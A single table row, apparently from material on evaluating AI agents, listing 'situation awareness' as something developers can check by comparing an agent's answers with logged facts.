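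| Situation awareness | Keep on trial, for one agent compared with itself | Developers can check an agent's answers against logged facts |
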